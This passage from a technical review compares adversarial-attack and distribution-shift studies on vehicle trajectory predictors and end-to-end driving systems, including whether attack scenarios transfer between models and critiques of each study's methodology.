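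The researchers also added noise to one observed position at a time and found that forecasts depended too heavily on the last one. Their attacks tended to make the largest changes near the end of the observed history. These findings support the idea that predictors share a weakness because they rely on recent positions.

The result may not carry over to cars, because the attack could move each position by up to 20 centimetres without checking that the resulting walk was smooth. The attack hardly affected Social Forces because avoiding collisions is one of that model's rules, but the model is also less accurate.

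### Altered roads

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed the road instead of the driving. They added a bend, a double bend or a series of waves ahead of the car in recorded Argoverse scenes, and slowed the car wherever its recorded speed was too high for the new curve. For each predictor, they then searched for the road shape that put the largest part of the forecast off the road.

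The three predictors, LaneGCN, DATF and WIMP, use the map in different ways. On the original roads, at most 2 percent of their forecasts left the road at any point. To test transfer, the researchers kept only the altered scenes that had worked on the source, so every source scores 100 percent on its own scenes. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that left the road:

| Scenes | LaneGCN | DATF | WIMP |
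|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on LaneGCN | 100 | 82 | 61 |
| Tuned on DATF | 44 | 100 | 46 |
| Tuned on WIMP | 63 | 82 | 100 |
| Own attack, before selection | 66 | 82 | 63 |

Scenes built against LaneGCN and WIMP harmed the other predictors about as much as attacks built directly against those predictors. This comparison is biased toward the transferred scenes because the researchers had removed those that failed against their original target. Scenes built against DATF did less harm, possibly because attacks on DATF succeeded so often that this filtering removed few of the easy scenes.

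A rule-based model that follows the lane centre stayed on the road in almost every altered scene. The scenes were therefore drivable, and a predictor that used the map properly could have forecast the motion in them.

No test used randomly chosen bends. LaneGCN's failure rate rose from 8 percent with the gentlest bends to 66 percent with the sharpest, so an arbitrary sharp bend might have caused failures nearly as often as a tuned one.

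Bahari and colleagues suspect that the predictors had learned to neglect the map. In most training scenes, the car's past movement already shows where it is going. When a bend begins after the observed stretch, past movement no longer indicates the turn. If so, these scenes transfer because the predictors all learned to neglect the map from the same recordings.

### Newer predictors

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested AutoBot, Wayformer, ADAPT and FJMP in *STEP*, a software platform for training and testing predictors under identical conditions. ADAPT and FJMP, both from 2023, forecast all the road users in a scene together. The test scenes came from rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. The attacks altered past and future accelerations and curvatures, as in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann,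 Hagenus and colleagues, 2025).

The source models were ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer, each trained only on rounD. FJMP was only a target, because its data processing meant the researchers could not compute the gradients they needed. The table gives the minADE over six paths, in metres, for predictors trained on rounD, with the change limited to one metre.

| Scenarios | ADAPT | FJMP | AutoBot | Wayformer |
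|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.74 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| Tuned on ADAPT | 2.32 | 12.52 | 14.49 | 10.31 |
| Tuned on AutoBot | 1.79 | 12.57 | 14.49 | 10.16 |
| Tuned on Wayformer | 1.83 | 12.66 | 14.49 | 10.23 |

At face value, scenarios tuned on other predictors transfer fully to FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need access to a vehicle's own predictor, because tuning on another model trained on similar data might be enough. ADAPT is the exception, since scenarios tuned on ADAPT itself raised its error by 34 percent, while those tuned on other predictors raised it by about 5 percent at most.

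But the errors are suspiciously uniform. With changes limited to 0.25 metres, AutoBot's errors on the three sets of scenarios, each tuned separately against a different network, were 14.478, 14.477 and 14.481 metres. Raising the limit to one metre added less than two centimetres. If the tuning caused the harm, the errors should depend on both the source model and the size of the change.

More likely, something common to all the altered scenes made these three predictors less accurate. The attack converts recorded positions into accelerations and curvatures and then back into positions, and Schumann and colleagues note that it also smooths the paths. They suggest that smoothing may have helped ADAPT, whose error was sometimes lower than on the original scenes. The same processing could have harmed the other predictors' accuracy, for example by changing some input in a way absent from their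 training data. ADAPT forecast most of the altered traffic about as well as the original, so the altered traffic was not impossible to predict.

A simple control would settle the question by putting the scenes through the same processing without an adversarial change and measuring the errors again. Schumann and colleagues report neither this control nor a test with random changes.

In the meantime, the part of the error that grows with the size of the change is a better guide. For scenarios tuned on ADAPT, the next table shows how much the error rose, in metres, when the limit on the change went from 0.25 metres to one metre. Taking this difference cancels any constant effect of the processing. The table includes versions of each predictor trained on Argoverse 2, a larger dataset recorded mostly in the United States, and versions trained on Argoverse 2 and then briefly on rounD.

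| Tested on | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Trained on both | Trained on rounD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.50 (own attack) |
| Wayformer | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| FJMP | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| AutoBot | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The ADAPT models trained on different data showed 74 and 87 percent of the own-attack increase. For the other architectures, the figure ranged from below zero to about 60 percent. This suggests that architecture matters more than training data, which fits AdvDO's high transfer rates between models that share a backbone. The evidence is thin, though, and a predictor that is already ten metres off may not react normally to a slightly larger change, which would hide some transfer.

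Schumann and colleagues also say that larger and more varied training data made predictors more robust. FJMP's error rose from 5.8 metres to at most 6.9 when it was trained on Argoverse 2, but from 2.0 to more than 12 when it was trained on rounD. The versions of FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer trained on both datasets had the same variety in their training data, yet their errors rose to between 9 and 12 metres, so variety alone did not protect them. The altered scenes seem mainly to have removed the accuracy that predictors had gained from training on rounD, which again suggests that the processing is the cause.

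ADAPT may be less robust than these results suggest. The score counts only the best of its six predicted paths, so it would not detect a scenario, built against another predictor, that made ADAPT give the wrong path the highest probability. Each result also appears to come from a single trained network. In a separate test on clean traffic, Schumann and colleagues trained each predictor nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2, and AutoBot's accuracy varied widely between runs. They did not repeat the attacks in this way, so it is unclear how much of ADAPT's advantage comes from its architecture rather than a favourable training run.

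## Predictors compared side by side

Many studies attack several predictors without testing one predictor's scenarios on another. The researchers repeat the search for each model, or change the roads or the mix of traffic, and then rank the predictors by how much their forecasts worsen. So far the rankings disagree, sometimes within a single paper. If the same architectures were hardest to mislead under every method, an assessor could learn something from a vehicle's design alone.

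### One predictor under different limits

Even for a single predictor, the measured harm depends heavily on the limits placed on the attack. Schumann and colleagues tested their 2025 method, which alters a car's future as well as its past, only on Trajectron++, so their experiment can't compare architectures. They used 1,024 left turns made by 16 people in a driving simulator, each with an oncoming self-driving vehicle, and the predictor forecast 1.2 seconds ahead. All the attacks had the same 0.9-metre limit on displacement.

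| What the attack altered | ADE (metres) | Average acceleration in the history (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions, with no physical limits | 4.045 | 53 |
| Positions, with limits from dataset statistics | 3.073 | 49 |
| Acceleration and curvature, past only | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and curvature, with the future path also kept near the recording | 0.250 | 0.9 |

The added error falls from 3.93 metres in the first attack to 0.14 in the last. Some of that drop comes from smaller changes to the car's history, because a car that must still complete its recorded turn has less freedom beforehand. The largest shift in the history averaged 84 centimetres in the fourth row and 15 in the fifth. Two predictors attacked in different papers could therefore differ more than twentyfold in added error for reasons unrelated to their design.

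The choice of measure also matters, because ADE alone would suggest that the false negative collision attack had no effect on Trajectron++. In this attack, the altered car is actually on course to hit the self-driving vehicle, and with drivable paths the attack produced a collision in 72 percent of cases. Yet the forecasts stayed as close to the recorded path as before, with an ADE between 0.105 and 0.123 metres.

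### Trajectron++ and ADAPT

A later paper adds a second predictor. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack separately on Trajectron++ and ADAPT. They also report results for both predictors without the defence. The table gives ADE in metres for three limits on how far the car may move from its recorded path.

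| Traffic | Predictor | Clean | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator left turns | Trajectron++ | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| Simulator left turns | ADAPT | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| German roundabouts | Trajectron++ | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| German roundabouts | ADAPT | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

Which architecture is more robust depends on the kind of traffic. On the simulator turns, the attack added more error to ADAPT than to Trajectron++ at every limit. On the roundabouts, it added about 40 times as much error to Trajectron++ as to ADAPT at the tightest limit (4.87 metres against 0.12).

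The roundabout result for Trajectron++ needs caution. Nearly all the harm appears at a limit of 25 centimetres, and quadrupling the limit adds only 1.35 metres. The STEP experiments on the same roundabouts showed a similar jump, which probably came from how the attack processes every path, regardless of the adversarial change. The jump here could have the same cause.

Subtracting each predictor's error at 0.25 metres from its error at one metre cancels any constant effect of that kind, and it changes the ranking again. Trajectron++'s error grows by 1.39 metres on the simulator turns and 1.35 on the roundabouts, while ADAPT's grows by 1.09 and 0.09. By this measure, Trajectron++ is more sensitive in both places. However, the subtraction would also remove any real harm from small changes, so it isn't a neutral correction.

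Comparing results across papers is risky even when the predictor and dataset have the same names. Trajectron++ has a clean error of 0.473 metres on the simulator turns here but 0.115 metres in the 2025 paper, perhaps because the forecasts differ in length.

### DTP-Attack on Trajectron++ and GRIP++

Li and colleagues also ran a new search against each predictor. DTP-Attack looks for the smallest change that pushes the error past a fixed threshold, so its results need to be read differently. The table gives the success rate at making a car appear to turn, brake or accelerate, followed by the results of the separate attack on forecast accuracy.

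| Predictor | Dataset | Success at changing the manoeuvre | ADE before → after (metres) | Factor | Change to the history (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 → 8.27 | 1.9 | 0.21 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 → 8.15 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 → 4.05 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| GRIP++ | ApolloScape | 76% | 1.66 → 4.68 | 2.8 | 0.29 |
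| Trajectron++ | ApolloScape | 80% | 1.00 → 4.23 | 4.2 | 0.36 |

The factor of 4.2 for Trajectron++ on ApolloScape mostly reflects a low clean error rather than fragility. The search aims for the same ADE threshold with every predictor, so the two without maps end up with similar errors under attack on each dataset. Dividing by a smaller clean error then gives a larger factor, even if the predictor is hard to attack.

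The size of the change is more informative, because a predictor that fails after a smaller change is more sensitive. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ failed after a change of 12 centimetres and GRIP++ after 21. The order reversed on ApolloScape, at 36 centimetres for Trajectron++ and 29 for GRIP++. But this measure still favours the more accurate predictor, because its error has further to rise before reaching the threshold (2.5 metres for Trajectron++ on ApolloScape, 1.8 for GRIP++).

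This problem mostly doesn't affect the success rates for changing the manoeuvre, because all the predictors' sideways errors start near zero. Without a map, the two architectures have nearly equal rates. Each test used 100 scenes, so a gap of three or four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The drop from 78 to 41 percent when Trajectron++ has a map is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the clearest sign so far that a map helps. Earlier experiments with maps were less encouraging. On the same dataset, the attack by Zhang and colleagues added more error to Trajectron++ with a map than without one. A map may keep the forecast in its lane when the history changes slightly but not when points can move by up to a metre, which would explain both results. Nobody appears to have tested this by running one attack at many sizes on Trajectron++ with and without a map.

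If the map forces the search to make larger changes, more of the results will fail DTP-Attack's check on vehicle dynamics. An attacker with a real car would face the same obstacle, so the map would still offer some protection. The map version's average error under the accuracy attack, 4.05 metres, is well below the 7.5-metre threshold for nuScenes, which suggests that many of those searches also failed.

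### Three networks at three crossings

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, published in May 2026, compares three models on a test car driving through crossings in the German city of Ingolstadt. They forecast the car's own path, so they are closer to planners than to the motion predictors discussed so far. All three read the same 97 numbers, which describe the car's motion, its position in the lane and the ten nearest road users:

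- The simplest is a plain feedforward network with two hidden layers.
- The transformer treats each nearby road user as a separate element and relates them to one another by attention.
- The third model uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A second network learns to tell the model's paths from human ones, and the model also trains to make its paths pass as human. Its own architecture is identical to the simple network's.

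Comparing the simple network with the inverse-reinforcement-learning model therefore tests the effect of the training method, and only the comparison with the transformer tests the effect of architecture.

All three predictors had average errors of about 5 or 6 centimetres without an attack. The stronger attack, which used ten gradient steps, added several metres to the final error. The table gives that increase in metres, and the averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

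| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 5.24 | 7.93 | 5.80 | 6.32 |
| Transformer | 6.73 | 5.30 | 6.75 | 6.26 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 5.79 | 7.91 | 5.21 | 6.30 |

The three models' averages are almost equal, and a different model did best at each crossing. The simple network came last only at the second crossing, by three centimetres. These results do not support the paper's claim that the models differ markedly in robustness and that the simple network suffers most.

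The transformer was the worst at the first and third crossings and by far the best at the second, a different pattern from the two models that share an architecture. Architecture could affect which situations are dangerous without affecting the average, or the models may have faced different traffic. The clean errors for the same model at the same crossing vary slightly between attack settings, which suggests that each setting used a separate drive. Differences in traffic between drives could account for a metre or two of error.

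With the weaker, single-step attack, final error rose by 1.83 to 1.88 metres in eight of the nine combinations of model and crossing. Such similar increases would be surprising if the attack had found flaws specific to each network. The attack can change every input number by 0.05 in either direction, regardless of what the number represents, which may explain the similarity. That change moves a nearby car by five centimetres, but when applied to lane curvature it can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

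A car following such a bend at 5 metres per second would be about 2.5 metres to the side after two seconds. A model that uses curvature correctly should forecast roughly that shift, and three accurate models should make similar forecasts. At least some of the measured error may therefore be a correct response to a false description of the road. A car could not produce that description by swaying, so these results are better evidence about corrupted data inside the vehicle than about adversarial driving.

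### Forecasts on bent roads

Bahari and colleagues, who altered the road instead of the driving, report results separately for each of their three road shapes. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which any part of the forecast left the road. The last column, from their supplement, excludes scenes that almost no attack could affect, such as those with a stationary car.

| Predictor | One bend | Two opposite bends | Waves | Worst of all three | Worst, without trivial scenes |
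|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 81 |
| WIMP | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 | 82 |
| DATF | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 | 99 |

DATF is clearly the most vulnerable, although its training included a term meant to keep forecasts on the road. Whether LaneGCN or WIMP is more vulnerable depends on the shape of the road, and their order also changes when the trivial scenes are dropped.

The three predictors were scored differently. LaneGCN gives a probability for each of its paths, so the researchers graded the most likely one. DATF and WIMP give no probabilities, so the researchers graded whichever path came closest to the true one. That test is more lenient, so DATF, the most vulnerable of the three, is probably even more vulnerable than the results show, and WIMP may actually be more fragile than LaneGCN.

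A predictor's score also depends on how well the search works. Against LaneGCN, a brute-force search over combinations of road parameters caused failures in 66 percent of scenes, compared with 40 to 45 percent for three standard optimisation methods. This gap is larger than the one between the most and least vulnerable predictors. Ranking predictors by the attacks built against each one is reliable only if the search comes equally close to the worst case for every model, which is hard to check. Brute force works here because a road shape has only a few parameters.

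In the transfer test, many of the altered scenes also defeated the other two predictors. The researchers then checked whether such roads exist. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 metres wide, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and a place the paper calls New Mexico, although the map links in the supplement lead to Mexico City. For each generated scene, they retrieved the ten most similar real locations and ran the predictor there. The supplement shows nine locations, and the forecasts leave the road at four of them. The paper gives no failure rate across all the retrieved locations.

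These examples show that the failures can occur on real road layouts, but not how often. The roads weren't selected independently of the predictor, because their similarity was measured with LaneGCN's own map-reading network. The test used real maps but not real traffic, so there was no driver's path to compare with the forecast.

*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* and *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (2023) both target maps. The second reports that subtle changes to the map raised forecast errors on nuScenes by 29 to 110 percent. The attacks worked both on predictors that take the map as an image and on those that take it as a set of connected points, so neither format is enough to protect a predictor.

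### Unfamiliar traffic without an attacker

Predictors can also be compared on unusual traffic that nobody has altered to mislead them. In August 2026, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, took about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset and withheld 15 percent that differed from the rest in one chosen way. They did this three times:

- For BackgroundAgents, they withheld the scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the self-driving vehicle, and deleted those road users before the test.
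- For EgoSafeShift, they withheld the scenes that scored highest for potential danger to the vehicle.
- For Environments, they withheld unusual road layouts, mostly long straight roads with few crossings.

Each predictor was trained on most of the remaining scenes, then tested on the rest of them and on the withheld traffic. This gives each predictor one error for familiar traffic and one for withheld traffic. Another version with a random split serves as the baseline.

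The researchers summarise the results in two scores, Quality and Stability, with the same formula:

score = average over five error measures of √(Rf/Pf × Rw/Pw)

P is the predictor's error and R is the error of a reference, on familiar (f) and withheld (w) traffic. For Quality, the reference is Naive, a small network whose only input is the past path of the vehicle being forecast. For Stability, the reference is the predictor itself, trained and tested on the random split. A higher score is better on both, and 1 means equal to the reference.

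On EgoSafeShift, for example, Wayformer had a minFDE of 2.11 metres on familiar traffic and 2.36 on withheld traffic, while Naive had 10.96 and 11.29. Wayformer's Quality for this measure is therefore √(10.96/2.11 × 11.29/2.36), or about 5.0. On the random split, Wayformer's minFDE was 2.31 and 2.33, so its Stability is √(2.31/2.11 × 2.33/2.36), or about 1.04.

The error rose by 11 percent from familiar to withheld traffic, although a Stability above 1 suggests that the shift did no harm. The score does not reflect the rise because removing the dangerous scenes made the familiar traffic easier. Stability therefore combines how well a predictor copes with new traffic and how well it does on the familiar traffic that remains.

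The next table averages each score over the three shifts and adds the absolute increase in minFDE from familiar to withheld traffic, calculated from the paper's figures. SceneTransformer is another transformer that forecasts several road users together.

| Predictor | minFDE on the random split (metres) | Quality | Stability | Rise in minFDE | Rise in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.33 | 2.80 | 0.95 | 14% | 0.33 |
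| AutoBot | 2.50 | 2.28 | 0.84 | 28% | 0.74 |
| MTR | 3.32 | 2.24 | 0.99 | 13% | 0.42 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.67 |
| Naive | 10.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4% | 0.45 |

Navarro and colleagues point out that the Quality and Stability rankings are nearly the reverse of each other. Naive ranks last in Quality and first in Stability. Its Stability is high because an error that is already ten metres barely changes in percentage terms when the traffic becomes unfamiliar.

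Measured in metres, however, error grew least for Wayformer, the most accurate predictor, and most for AutoBot, which was nearly as accurate. So the claim that accurate predictors are less stable depends largely on dividing by the clean error, as it did with DTP-Attack's factor of 4.2.

Naive also helps to interpret BackgroundAgents. Deleting irrelevant road users should leave a good forecast unchanged, but minFDE rose by 21 to 27 percent for the four transformers. It rose by 12 percent for Naive too, which doesn't take other road users as input, so their removal can't have caused that increase. The withheld scenes must have been harder, which perhaps explains half of the transformers' increase as well.

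Each predictor was trained only once per shift, so luck in training can't be ruled out as a cause of the differences, which the researchers attribute entirely to the shift. For example, Wayformer's lowest Stability was 0.89, on Environments. Its minFDE on familiar traffic there was already 2.72 metres, compared with 2.31 on the random split, while the other transformers did about as well as on the random split, or better. A poor training run would explain Wayformer's low Stability just as well as a weakness on unfamiliar roads would.

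AutoBot's average error is also oddly close to its final error (2.45 metres against 2.50 on the random split's test scenes), while the other predictors' average error is well under half their final error. If a scoring fault explains this, AutoBot's Quality should be higher.

The comparison covers a narrow range of designs, since all four of the stronger predictors are transformers. Size doesn't determine either ranking, though the four vary from 1.5 million parameters in AutoBot to 27 million in MTR, which the researchers had cut to less than half its usual size.

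### Does one ranking hold?

No group of predictors has gone through all three kinds of test. Trajectron++ was tested only in the attacks on driving; LaneGCN, WIMP and DATF only on the bent roads; and MTR only on the unfamiliar traffic. AutoBot and Wayformer are the main predictors tested in more than one way. AutoBot did worse than Wayformer under attack in STEP, and its performance dropped more on the unfamiliar traffic, but the doubts about STEP's processing make this weak evidence that their ranking is stable across tests.

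Where the same two predictors were tested in more than one place, the order usually changed. Clean accuracy was not much help in predicting it:

| Comparison | More accurate on clean traffic | Less affected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator turns, added ADE | Trajectron++ | Trajectron++ |
| Roundabouts, added ADE | Trajectron++ | ADAPT |
| DTP-Attack on nuScenes, size of change needed | Trajectron++ | GRIP++ |
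| DTP-Attack on ApolloScape, size of change needed | Trajectron++ | Trajectron++ |
| Ingolstadt crossings, average added final error | Practically tied | Practically tied |
| Unfamiliar Waymo traffic, rise in metres | Wayformer | Wayformer |
| Unfamiliar Waymo traffic, Stability | Wayformer | Naive |

The bent roads can't settle the question either, because the predictors showed large differences under attack but almost none on the original roads. Hardly any forecasts left the original roads, and Bahari and colleagues traced more than 90 percent of those cases to mistakes in the dataset's map.

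The pattern is roughly consistent with accuracy and sensitivity being only loosely related. Using a map can make a predictor more accurate and may also make it harder to mislead. A predictor can also gain accuracy by responding more closely to small movements, but this may make it easier to mislead. Two predictors with the same clean error may have reached it in either way. The inputs and the traffic therefore seem to be a better guide to how easily a predictor is misled than a label such as "graph-based" or "transformer", although the evidence for this comes mostly from the one clear result with a map.

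### Why equal vulnerability is not a shared weakness

If DTP-Attack succeeds about equally often against GRIP++ and Trajectron++, that does not show that the two have the same weakness or that scenarios built against one would defeat the other. An attack built against a predictor measures how far that predictor's forecast can be shifted, while transfer depends on whether the same perturbation misleads both predictors. Li and colleagues come close to inferring a shared weakness when they take their attack's consistent success as evidence of fundamental vulnerabilities in current prediction systems.

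Two invented predictors illustrate the difference. Predictor A estimates a car's sideways movement from its last two positions but assumes the car drives at the speed limit. Predictor B estimates the car's speed from the last two positions but assumes it follows the centre of its lane. An attack on A that moves the last position 20 centimetres to the side shifts A's forecast by an average of 0.9 metres over six steps. An attack on B that moves the last position 20 centimetres forwards shifts B's forecast by the same average amount. But the sideways attack doesn't shift B's forecast at all, and the forward attack shifts A's by only 20 centimetres.

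Two real predictors can also be about equally vulnerable to attacks tuned on each of them, whether or not attacks tuned on one work well on the other. In the ApolloScape experiment of Zhang and colleagues, such attacks left GRIP++ and Trajectron++ with almost identical errors, but histories tuned on GRIP++ did only about a tenth as much harm to Trajectron++ as histories tuned on Trajectron++ itself. LaneGCN and WIMP were also about equally vulnerable on the bent roads, but there more than 60 percent of the scenes that defeated one also defeated the other.

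The reverse mistake is possible too. The two straight-line predictors described earlier differed about threefold in sensitivity, yet they shared most of their weakness.

Similar average errors on unfamiliar traffic also don't show whether two predictors fail on the same scenes. Navarro and colleagues gave every predictor the same withheld scenes, and MTR's and Wayformer's errors rose by nearly the same percentage. That could happen whether their large errors fell on exactly the same scenes or on almost entirely different ones. Comparing the errors scene by scene would show how much they overlap.

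The attack studies lack a test of the same scenarios on a second predictor, which would take little extra computation. DTP-Attack used up to 1,000 queries to build each scenario. Once Li and colleagues had the finished histories for GRIP++, trying one on Trajectron++ would have taken one more forecast.

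## Transfer between complete driving systems

A wrong forecast matters only if it changes how the vehicle drives. Some researchers therefore attack complete driving systems, which turn sensor data into a planned path, and count collisions instead of measuring forecast error in metres. When a scenario built against one system is tested on another, the perception, forecasting and planning all change together. The results are therefore weaker evidence about forecasting architectures, but they are closer to what an assessor faces with a finished vehicle.

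### AdvSim's four systems

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021, *AdvSim*) started from 409 recorded scenes with other traffic close to the self-driving vehicle. In each scene, they used a bicycle model to give one nearby car a new path. Their search could also change the car's starting position, heading and speed, so it produced different manoeuvres rather than small deviations. They rejected any path that left the road, hit other traffic or crossed the route taken by the recording vehicle's human driver, so at least one safe route always existed.

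To make the laser scans match the car's new path, AdvSim removes the car from its old position in each scan, fills the gap with simulated background, and inserts the car at its new position along with the shadow it casts on whatever is behind it. The driving system receives one second of these scans and returns a plan for the next five seconds. A path scores higher if the plan leads to a collision or strays from the human's route. The search method, Bayesian optimisation, needs only the system's plans and no access to its internals. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next path to try, 75 times in all.

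The four systems differ in how they get from scans to a plan:

- IL (imitation learning) goes straight from the scans and the map to a path.
- NMP computes a cost for every place the vehicle could drive to, and learns to detect and forecast other traffic as a side task.
- PLT detects and forecasts other road users, then passes the forecasts to a planner with readable safety costs.
- P3 forecasts which patches of road will be occupied and uses that as its safety cost.

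The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the plan hits another road user within five seconds. Rows are sources and columns are targets.

| Tuned on | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered scenes) | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| IL | 25.2 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| NMP | 24.9 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.0 |

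At first sight everything transfers to IL, which crashes in 21 to 26 percent of scenes whichever system they came from. But IL also crashes in 20 percent of ordinary scenes. Subtracting the first row leaves the change in percentage points:

| Tuned on | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | +4.8 | +2.6 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| NMP | +4.5 | +27.7 | +2.4 | +5.5 |
| PLT | +0.8 | +7.0 | +19.5 | +4.6 |
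| P3 | +6.0 | +9.7 | +10.1 | +23.5 |

For NMP, PLT and P3 as targets, borrowed scenarios did on average about 17 percent of the harm of an own attack, with a range from −13 to 52 percent. (The ratio means little for IL, because its own attack added so few collisions.)

Scenarios tuned on IL were less dangerous for PLT and P3 than the unaltered scenes were. The differences are about eleven scenes for PLT and seven for P3, so chance may explain much of them. The alterations may also prevent some crashes, because moving a car removes any danger its original path posed, such as a collision with P3's planned path. The new path must also stay clear of the human driver's route, which may protect PLT and P3 because they keep fairly close to it. On unaltered scenes, they end about 5 metres from that route after five seconds, compared with about 9 metres for IL and NMP.

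Scenarios tuned on P3 transferred best, to all three other systems. Wang and colleagues connect this with P3's greater robustness, which would fit the finding that attacks transferred better from hardened image classifiers. PLT uses the same core network as P3, which might explain the transfer between those two. But scenarios tuned on PLT added only 4.6 points to P3's collision rate, while scenarios tuned on P3 added 10.1 points to PLT's, so the shared network can't be the full explanation.

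AdvSim does not compare its altered paths with randomly chosen ones, but the IL row is a rough substitute. The attack on IL barely worked, so its altered paths should be fairly close to arbitrary ones, and PLT and P3 performed no worse on them. Most of the extra collisions from the other three sources therefore probably come from the tuning.

The apparent loss in transfer also depends on the quality of the search used for comparison. Two weaker search methods, run directly against P3, reached collision rates of only 14.6 and 14.7 percent, while scenarios transferred from NMP reached 14.0 percent without any queries to P3.

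NMP and PLT also output forecasts, so they allow a first comparison between forecast error and crashes. Under attacks built against each system, the forecast error at five seconds rose by 0.41 metres for NMP and 0.43 for PLT, but collisions rose by 27.7 points for NMP and 19.5 for PLT. Wang and colleagues credit PLT's smaller rise in collisions to its planner, which combines learned and hand-written costs. But the forecast errors are averages over all the vehicles in view, so they could hide a larger difference for the car involved in the collision.

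All of these crashes are simulated. The system makes one plan, the simulation follows it for five seconds without revising it, and other road users don't react. This is presumably why even P3 hits something in one in twelve ordinary scenes.

*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) transfers its scenario generator to new planners, rather than finished scenarios. The generator combines a large diffusion model, which produces realistic traffic, with a small separate model that steers the traffic towards collisions. Only the small model needs adjusting for a new planner, using a few warm-up episodes. This makes testing less work but, like DTP-Attack, which runs a new search for each predictor, it doesn't test whether finished scenarios transfer.

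### Challenger and the missing baseline

Newer driving systems mostly work from cameras, so a test has to supply video. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) take a scene from nuScenes, pick a background car at random and use a diffusion model to propose paths for it. A simulated controller and a bicycle model turn each proposal into motion the car could physically perform. Paths score higher if they stay on the road, hit nothing and come close to the self-driving vehicle's recorded route. The best paths go through several rounds of small random changes and rescoring. Xu, Li and colleagues render only the final scene as video, from six camera angles, which takes about half of the 14 minutes each scene needs.

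The scoring rule uses the recorded route and does not query a driving model. Xu and colleagues considered rendering every candidate and running a driving model on it, but decided this would take too much computation. The scenes therefore have no source model, meaning nobody tuned them against any system's behaviour.

Adversarial scenarios built against one driving system still cause trouble for others. The table gives the percentage of plans that collide, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive are end-to-end systems, which plan a path from camera images.

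| System | Recorded video | Same scenes, re-rendered | Challenger scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.95 |
| VAD | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.05 |
| SparseDrive | 0.107 | 0.156 | 1.026 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.671 |

The middle column shows results for ordinary traffic rendered by the same video generator, a kind of control that the STEP experiments on roundabouts lacked. Collisions hardly rise in this control, so the adversarial driving causes the extra collisions rather than the artificial images. Compared with the control, adversarial traffic increases collisions by a factor of about 12 for UniAD, 19 for VAD, 7 for SparseDrive and 10 for DiffusionDrive.

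In a smaller test of the scoring rule on 20 scenes, UniAD collided in 6.17 percent of cases with the full method and in 0.80 percent without the scoring and refinement rounds. Coming close to the recorded route was enough to produce most of the effect, without any knowledge of UniAD.

To study transfer, Xu and colleagues run one driving system on the finished scenes, keep those in which it collides at least once, and test the other three systems on them. They find that a large share of these scenes also defeat the other systems, and suggest that current systems may have vulnerabilities in common.

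However, filtering only selects scenes and doesn't tune or change them, so these figures measure how much the two systems' failures overlap. Interpreting that overlap requires each system's failure rate on all the scenes before filtering, which neither version of the paper gives. If VAD fails in 80 percent of all the scenes, a failure rate of 81.5 percent on the scenes that defeated UniAD doesn't show that those scenes are much harder for VAD than the rest.

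The published percentages can be used to estimate how often each system failed. All twelve are consistent with a single pool of scenes, and the smallest counts that fit are 81 failures for UniAD, 96 for VAD, 94 for SparseDrive and 100 for DiffusionDrive. With these counts, UniAD and VAD would both have failed in 66 scenes, which is 81.5 percent of 81 and 68.8 percent of 96. VAD and DiffusionDrive would have failed in 140 different scenes between them, so the pool held at least that many. The first row below assumes that the pool was the 156 scenes in the finished Challenger dataset.

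| Scenes kept | UniAD fails | VAD fails | SparseDrive fails | DiffusionDrive fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (estimated) | 52% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Those that defeat UniAD | – | 81.5% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Those that defeat VAD | 68.8% | – | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Those that defeat SparseDrive | 44.7% | 59.6% | – | 85.1% |
| Those that defeat DiffusionDrive | 51.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | – |

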